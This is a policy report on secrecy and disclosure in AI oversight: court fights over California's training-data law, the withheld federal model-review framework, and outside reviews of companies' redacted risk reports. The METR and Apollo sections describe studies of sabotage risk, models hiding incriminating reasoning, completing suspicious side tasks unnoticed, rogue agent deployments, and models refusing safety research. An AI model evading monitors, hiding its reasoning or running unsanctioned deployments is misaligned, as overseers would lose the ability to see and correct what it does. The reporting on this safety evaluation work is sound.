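No company seems to have challenged the secrecy rules in SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court. The nearest case concerns AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers twelve topics, including the sources of the data and whether the data contain personal information. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator could learn from the summary which datasets a developer used, but not whether they included a particular drawing.

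Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It makes three constitutional claims:

- Forced disclosure takes its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. Goodwin (2026) summarises the reasoning: good data largely determine how well a model performs, so developers spend heavily on finding them.
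- The law compels the company to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.
- The law is too vague for companies to know what it requires.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court in central California, refused to block the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land, he accepted that xAI had the right to sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. He also accepted that datasets, and details about them, could in theory be trade secrets. But Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes him as finding the takings claim unlikely to succeed "as pled", since xAI had written about the industry in general terms without showing which of its own secrets the summary would reveal. Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. This counts somewhat against xAI, though its rivals may have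 less unusual data to protect.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". California replied that the law serves an important public interest in transparency. In Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, two supporters of the law compare the summary to an ingredient label and argue that courts have long let governments require basic facts about products. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited their court's recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November.

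Lawfare expects the takings argument to return, because regulators often respond to AI risks by requiring disclosure. The argument looks weak against SB 53's public documents. A developer that can redact its trade secrets will struggle to show that the state has taken them, particularly if courts require it to identify the secrets at stake, as the court did in Bernal. The argument looks stronger for the confidential reports, because developers submit them under a promise of secrecy, as Monsanto did with some of its pesticide data. If California later decided to make the incident reports public, it would be much safer to release only those filed after the change.

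The free-speech claim may threaten safety laws more than it threatens AB 2013. American courts are more reluctant to let governments compel opinions than facts, and a safety framework is largely the company's own judgement about dangers that experts dispute, while a list of data sources is mostly factual. However, SB 53 lets each developer describe its own approach without prescribing a view of the risks, so it doesn't force anyone to repeat the state's message. A ruling for California on training data would help to defend safety disclosures, but it wouldn't settle whether the state can require them.

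### Federal pre-emption

Federal action had not displaced either state's law by late November 2026. President Trump has issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT said in April that California's and New York's laws could be prime targets. The administration has also called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so displacing these laws would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. New York has opened its registration portal, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) still advised developers to prepare for 1 January.

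SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Both California and New York can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, provided the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of every report. California's act has no such requirement, so a federal agency might hold the only official copy of a Californian company's incident report, and federal exemptions from disclosure would then determine who could read it.

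## The unpublished US federal testing framework

The federal government has published few results from its tests of American models, and in October 2026 it refused to release any part of the framework under which companies now submit models for review. California and New York keep developers' incident reports confidential, but their laws on what developers must report are public.

### More than 40 tests and a handful of reports

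A small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, does the testing. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and has since replaced "AI" in its name with "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term. It can't compel a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

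On 5 May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the best official description of the work. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers could see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its protections. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

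At least seven reports on particular models are public. Two date from late 2024, when the centre and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The other five cover Chinese models:

- several DeepSeek models, in 2025
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which the centre tested in November 2025
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, which trailed the leading American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*
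- Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026
- Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026, another joint test with the British

When NIST released the DeepSeek results, it explained that the president's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Most of these models have public weights, so the centre needed no agreement to test them. They are therefore probably not among the 40, and the public may have seen reports on only two of those. The published evaluations of Chinese models show that they lag behind American ones, but not how dangerous the American ones are.

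In June 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre also had to take down its May announcement, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The halt can't have been complete, because the last two reports on Chinese models came out after it.

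NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests that scores can be published without much danger. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the most capable American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, reached an average of step 28.5. From these averages, a reader can see roughly how capable the models are, but an attacker gets nothing to copy.

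OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that the American centre found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA's director would use the benchmark to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

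Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. Officials help choose these partners, which are outside organisations given early access partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence.

The benchmark was classified but the framework was not, so outsiders expected to be able to read it. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials briefed companies on the framework at the White House. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI,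 Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft attended.

Nobody has published a list of signatories, and it isn't clear that companies had to sign anything. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. They may not have felt entirely free to refuse, because in June the government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company strengthened their security.

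What outsiders know of the contents comes from people briefed at the meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted anonymously:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- It leaves out open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access.
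- Officials from several offices carry out the review.

The administration has never fully explained the secrecy. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House argued national-security tests could contain classified information. That is a reason to withhold the tests, but as for the framework, the official who spoke to Axios said only that if something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

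### The Protect Democracy suit

Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The complaint calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's view that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may have them, without authority from Congress.

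The group asked for an injunction requiring release of the unclassified records by 30 September. Instead, the two sides reached an agreement that month, and the group narrowed its request to four items: the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE (a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same order created), the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes.

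On 30 October the cyber director's office withheld everything it had found, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* broke the news on 2 November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
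| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of the executive order, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims by 6 November. They vary in strength.

Exemption 1, for classified information, should fit the framework better than it fits a developer's test notes, because the government wrote the framework. The government's case is weakest on timing. In August an official implied that the framework was unclassified, but by October the government was claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified it in between. The 2009 executive order on classification allows an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only with the involvement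 of the agency's top officials, so a judge could reasonably ask who classified the framework and when.

The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects. The act protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. It might cover part of a developer's submission but seems a poor fit for seven pages of rules that officials drafted. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* noted in July that the act's protections were authorised only until 30 September, although information shared before an expiry date stays protected.

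Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications. The protection for deliberations generally ends once the government adopts a policy, because courts don't let agencies apply secret law. The secret law argument failed in the 737 MAX case because Boeing's methods bound nobody else. Protect Democracy has a stronger argument because the framework applies to every developer of a covered model, but the government can reply that the framework is voluntary and so binds nobody. The privilege for presidential communications can also cover final documents, so the government may be safer relying on it.

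The government is more likely to succeed in keeping the trusted partners' names secret. It says the names come from confidential customer lists, which Exemption 4 typically protects. The security reason is stronger, because a published list would show hackers which organisations hold powerful unreleased models.

The index shows that officials were clearing partners for early access on 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework. The only record they identified on the legal authority for the two schemes is a draft of the executive order, with discussion involving the Justice Department's lawyers. They listed no records on the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

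### Secret tests and secret rules

Some of this secrecy is necessary. A developer that could read the benchmark could train its model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker who read it could look for abilities the testers don't measure. The Congressional Research Service also warns that storing sensitive model details in federal systems makes those systems a target.

Critics mostly want the government to publish the rules, not the tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wrote in a post Nolan quoted that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Rules of this kind set out which models qualify, who decides, whether a developer can object, and what officials may do with what they learn. Publishing them seems unlikely to help someone attack a target such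 as a power station.

The European Union has shown that testing rules can be public while the test questions stay secret, as they do under its 2026 regulation on testing models. The president's order made much the same distinction when it classified the benchmark but not the framework.

The government could answer that the seven pages repeat the classified threshold or describe secure facilities. It would then have to release the rest, unless no meaningful part could be separated. Its claim that none can be is hard to believe, because Axios reported the document's main points within days. Those reports don't oblige the government to release anything, since only an official disclosure defeats an exemption, but they make the predicted damage look less likely. If the framework really leaves its key terms undefined, an attacker couldn't learn from it where the threshold lies.

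Keeping the framework secret also hides what the government has promised developers. The order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the models that companies hand over, and the framework was supposed to set out those terms. As Monsanto's case showed, the government can owe compensation if it breaks such promises. Congress might pass a disclosure law for AI test results without knowing what officials had promised.

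Developers not involved in the discussions are the worst placed to respond. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source labs worry the framework could entrench "government-approved" closed models. The objection doesn't come only from people who want stricter oversight. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". CyberScoop reported that senators, in a letter to the administration about its export controls, conceded that the security concerns might have been real but warned that even justified interventions do harm when their standards are opaque.

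### Staff reporting to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the testing centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On 8 November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The White House had forced out one director in April after four days, and his successor resigned a few months later.

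Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that officials could soften or withhold findings to please the industry, or use them against companies that have fallen out with the administration. Nobody has produced evidence that officials have done this with a test result, but so few results are published that outsiders would struggle to find any.

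In August Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department why the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). He could ask because earlier reports on Chinese models had covered the subject and the latest did not. Without published reports, readers could not tell if officials dropped a section from the tests of an American model.

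Other checks have weakened too. On 19 August the Commerce Department removed commitments not to suppress, delay or alter data from its scientific integrity policy, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter concerns economic statistics, but the policy also covers the testing centre, which belongs to one of the department's agencies. Congress has had little success in getting answers from the department. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that it had not produced "a single responsive document" for her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). She set a deadline of 6 November, but as a member of the minority party she can't enforce it.

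## Redacted risk reports and outside reviewers at AI companies

Federal testers publish so little about American AI models that outsiders learn about the dangers mostly from the developers, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out. Some companies now let an outside reviewer read the evidence they won't publish. The company writes a risk report and decides which passages to redact. The reviewer signs a nondisclosure agreement, reads the full text, questions the company's staff and writes an opinion on the company's reasoning and redactions. The public gets the redacted report and the opinion.

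Outside reviewers check an AI company's redactions much as European Medicines Agency staff check those that drug companies propose, but the reviewers can't reject a redaction. They can only tell readers that they disagree, if their contract with the company allows it. California's SB 53 doesn't require this review and leaves redactions to the developer.

The best-documented reviews come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. A company can still prevent a review by withholding the material METR would need.

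### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report on sabotage, meaning harmful things a model does on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models very low, and METR agreed. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also asked for a public judgement of its redactions on four points:

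- their general nature and scope
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave for them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any of them was material to METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic redacted details of how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. It said it did this to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and fair. Publishing the passages would plausibly have helped competitors, and METR thought the benefit to transparency or safety would have been marginal or negative.

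The case for Opus 4.1 depended partly on how much more capable each model was than the one before, and Anthropic had redacted its evidence on this. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation a model's training would have needed with a fixed set of algorithms. METR said that these were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment and that it could not directly verify the estimate, so readers knew which evidence they were taking on trust.

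The review also improved the report. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its opinion would depend on. Anthropic replied that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish the answers. To check the company's honesty, it had also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published.

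Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and contained five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) corrected two of these labels. METR found that one passage was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. METR thought that disclosing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm.

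Much of what METR learned had never been in the report, so a count of redactions would not include it. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR withdrew or softened several objections as a result. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. It dropped this objection after Anthropic explained the reason, which readers still don't know. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic should have included such information in the report.

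Anthropic's private answers sometimes made METR more doubtful. Anthropic disclosed that its experiments testing whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower than the published one. The lower score was reassuring about the model, but the problems made METR slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes elsewhere in the report. Readers know about the problems only because METR mentioned them.

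Anthropic could have vetoed the March review altogether, and METR said this was because the process was still a pilot. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about training. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one of the draft it first received and one of Anthropic's revised draft, and recommended reading the earlier version. Anthropic's revisions resolved two significant objections and six minor ones. Readers can compare the two versions to see what the company fixed under review.

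METR's May review is the best argument for outside reviewers, although the section it examined contained no marked redactions. That section covered whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 thought so. Five had at first answered differently, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered no, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

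METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR also saw the questions that staff answered. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, which is poor support for a conclusion that the risk is very low. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field during months of public use. METR again left open whether Anthropic should have published more of the underlying material.

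Anthropic's August 2026 report led to two more reviews, which METR published on 20 October and 5 November. The second was again about automated research. In August Anthropic had said AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports. This is a more serious criticism than calling a redaction unnecessary, because it implies that the published text gave readers the wrong impression. FDA officials found much the same when they compared rejection letters with companies' press releases, but their comparison came out years after the events, while METR's came out within three months.

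### Four companies in one report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which unpublished facts could appear in the public version.

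In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response. Publishing without company approval was progress, but it didn't immediately become the norm. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its account of testing another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

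METR was unusually frank about how much it had conceded to get the four companies to take part:

- Any of them could leave without METR telling the public, up to the point of approving its own facts.
- They could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.
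- It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment.

It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. A reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

Some of the concessions are more worrying than others. Dropping a weak claim that hardly matters is ordinary editing. Letting companies withdraw silently is worse, because a company with alarming findings has the most reason to withdraw, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. Avoiding comparisons also has a drawback, since a legislator or a customer would probably like to know which company has the biggest problem. METR says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

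### The study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's most heavily redacted work is its study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 people and reviewing scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal forecasts. Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages.

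Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information supporting them. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. It also removed the detailed list of data METR had seen and the analysis of what might soon slow progress. The remaining evidence was mainly a benchmark comparison, which showed scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence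 interval 1.5 to 2.8). The redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to KSL.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint, includes METR's statement on the redactions. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to fit the pieces together.

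That admission weakens the case for relying on a single reviewer. A trustworthy summary loses little when the evidence points clearly one way, but experts might read ambiguous evidence differently, as two teams did with the Tamiflu trials. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can debate the evidence from the November study in that way.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions the same day. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that he is also the company's responsible scaling officer. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros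 and cons, and he promised a report with the company's own analysis.

The roadmap argument falls between the two usual reasons for secrecy. It concerns public safety, but Anthropic wants to keep the information from rival developers rather than attackers. Almost any valuable training method would qualify, so a company could use the argument to withhold whatever it already wanted to keep from competitors. The argument could still be right, since someone who believes that faster AI research is dangerous should not want to publish instructions for it. But it is much stronger for methods than for measurements. A rival would learn much more from a description of a new training technique than from an estimate of how much such techniques had sped up Anthropic's progress or how soon the gains might run out.

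The missing evidence also bears on whether Anthropic has kept its own promises. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Outsiders can compare the policy with the published estimate, but not with the evidence METR found most persuasive.

Critics have mostly blamed the terms rather than METR. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would have preferred fewer redactions but would accept them if that was the only way to get the report. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wanted legislators to read the full text. The proposal is a good reply to McCandlish, because a committee that kept the report confidential would not help Anthropic's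 rivals or give anyone a roadmap.

### The terms announced in October and November 2026

While the study was under way, Anthropic agreed to much better terms for METR's later work. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees would get company laptops, office space, and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified.

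Anthropic has so far offered these terms only to METR. Evaluators in a middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

McCandlish said that the November study began well before this programme and was separate from it. Under the October terms, Anthropic would probably have had to redact less of the study, since staffing figures and forecasts don't clearly fall into the categories that CNA lists. Much would depend on how broadly the company interpreted "architecture".

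OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will run two assessments, one on alignment and one on monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Goodfire will publish its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

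Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. When OpenAI announced the programme, it also kept the right to request delays in publication.

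Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which gives readers a useful signal. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumors, but it also keeps an employee's warning, which may not be written down anywhere, from the public unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo does the further work to establish it.

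The programme disappointed many AI safety researchers because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

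Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the source for this criticism is Apollo's own announcement. Withholding evidence from a reviewer is worse than redacting it from the published report, because the reviewer may not know enough to tell readers whether the missing evidence matters.

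The table sets out how far each company could control what reviewers published.

| Review | Could the company block publication? | What could it remove? | What could the reviewer say about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, March 2026 | Yes | Sensitive information | That they had happened |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but it could leave silently | Any unpublished information about itself | Whatever METR thought important |
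| GPT-5.6 Sol test, June 2026 | Yes | OpenAI had to approve the whole post | METR disclosed the approval |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | No | A few listed kinds of information | What kind they were, and whether they were justified |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Not the overall conclusions | Any non-public information | Whether the findings depended on them |
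| Apollo's team inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | No, but it can request a delay | Confidential information, including evidence | How they affect the conclusions |

The companies wrote or negotiated all of these terms and can change them for the next review. UA.News reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, so more such contracts are likely.

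### Proposals for dividing the evidence

When a company redacts a report, outside reviewers see nearly all of the evidence and the public sees only the unredacted parts. Several proposals would create more levels of access.

METR published its views on what companies should share about frontier risks in June 2025. Its more detailed proposal, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, followed in October 2026 and starts from the questions the public needs answered. Developers would work with METR to produce and share evidence on three subjects:

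- what a company's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be suppressing signs of something worse
- whether the company's agents could get away with serious harm
- how much AI is accelerating the company's own research

Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that reviewers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is narrower than what METR proposed for alignment.

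The proposal would improve the questions but still leave one organisation to interpret the answers. The legal scholar Christopher Morten has argued for letting more people see the corporate secrets that American agencies hold. He says an agency can disclose a secret to selected people, such as researchers, who accept limits on how they use it, instead of either publishing it or withholding it from everyone. The pesticide law's affirmation, which keeps companies' studies away from multinational competitors, already works this way, as do the European Commission's rules that let an accused AI developer's named advisers read rivals' documents.

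Like the pesticide affirmation, controlled disclosure suits commercial secrets better than security-sensitive information. A university economist who signs an agreement not to share Anthropic's staffing figures has little reason to break it, and Anthropic could sue if she did. But each additional reader gives someone another chance to steal a dangerous passage, and METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026.

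Under such a scheme, the November study could have had three versions. The public would get the size of the speed-up, METR's view of whether anything was likely to slow it, and the kinds of evidence behind both. Several vetted teams would read the measurements and forecasts and publish their own, possibly conflicting, interpretations. Only the government would receive the training methods.

Government review is the hardest kind to arrange in the United States. Neither the voluntary federal tests nor California's law entitles officials to the full text, so without a subpoena Anthropic can decide how much they see. It can also choose the vetted readers. A reviewer that depends on the company for access has a reason to be tactful, as METR admitted, so it would be better for a regulator or another independent body to choose the reviewers.

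The European Union is further along, because the Model Reports that Anthropic has agreed to give the AI Office must cover its planned techniques and any new ways it has found to make models more capable. The AI Office may therefore already have, or soon receive, some of the information that Anthropic removed from METR's study.

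## Sharing confidential evidence between governments

American and British officials test some of the same models that the European Commission's AI Office supervises, but neither country's testing institute has a legal right to the Model Reports that developers send to the Office. If the institutes could read these reports, they would have less need to repeat tests and might learn of a danger before it hurt anyone in their own countries.

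An authority that holds a developer's safety evidence may have promised not to pass it on. National law may also forbid sharing, as the Trade Secrets Act can in the United States. Once the evidence is abroad, people there may be able to request it under their own freedom-of-information law. Drug regulators have been working through these problems since the 1990s.

### How drug regulators share company secrets

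By default, FDA's regulations give messages to foreign officials "the same status as communications with any member of the public" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Communications with foreign government officials*, 21 CFR 20.89, 2015). Once FDA has given a record to one member of the public, it must normally make that record available to everyone. Without an exception, sending a company's data to a regulator in London could therefore have made the data available to everyone.

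FDA adopted the main exception in November 1993. It had received 22 comments, 15 of them from manufacturers, according to Pink Sheet's *Confidential Information Release May Require Written Authorization*. FDA can now give a foreign regulator confidential commercial information without making it public, on two main conditions:

- The regulator states in writing that it has the authority to protect the information, and promises not to disclose it unless the company agrees or FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential.
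- FDA finds that the company has consented, or that sharing would serve public health.

The regulation also says that if a foreign regulator sends FDA a company's secrets, FDA protects them as if the company had submitted them itself. FDA expected such exchanges to reduce duplicated work and contradictory requirements.

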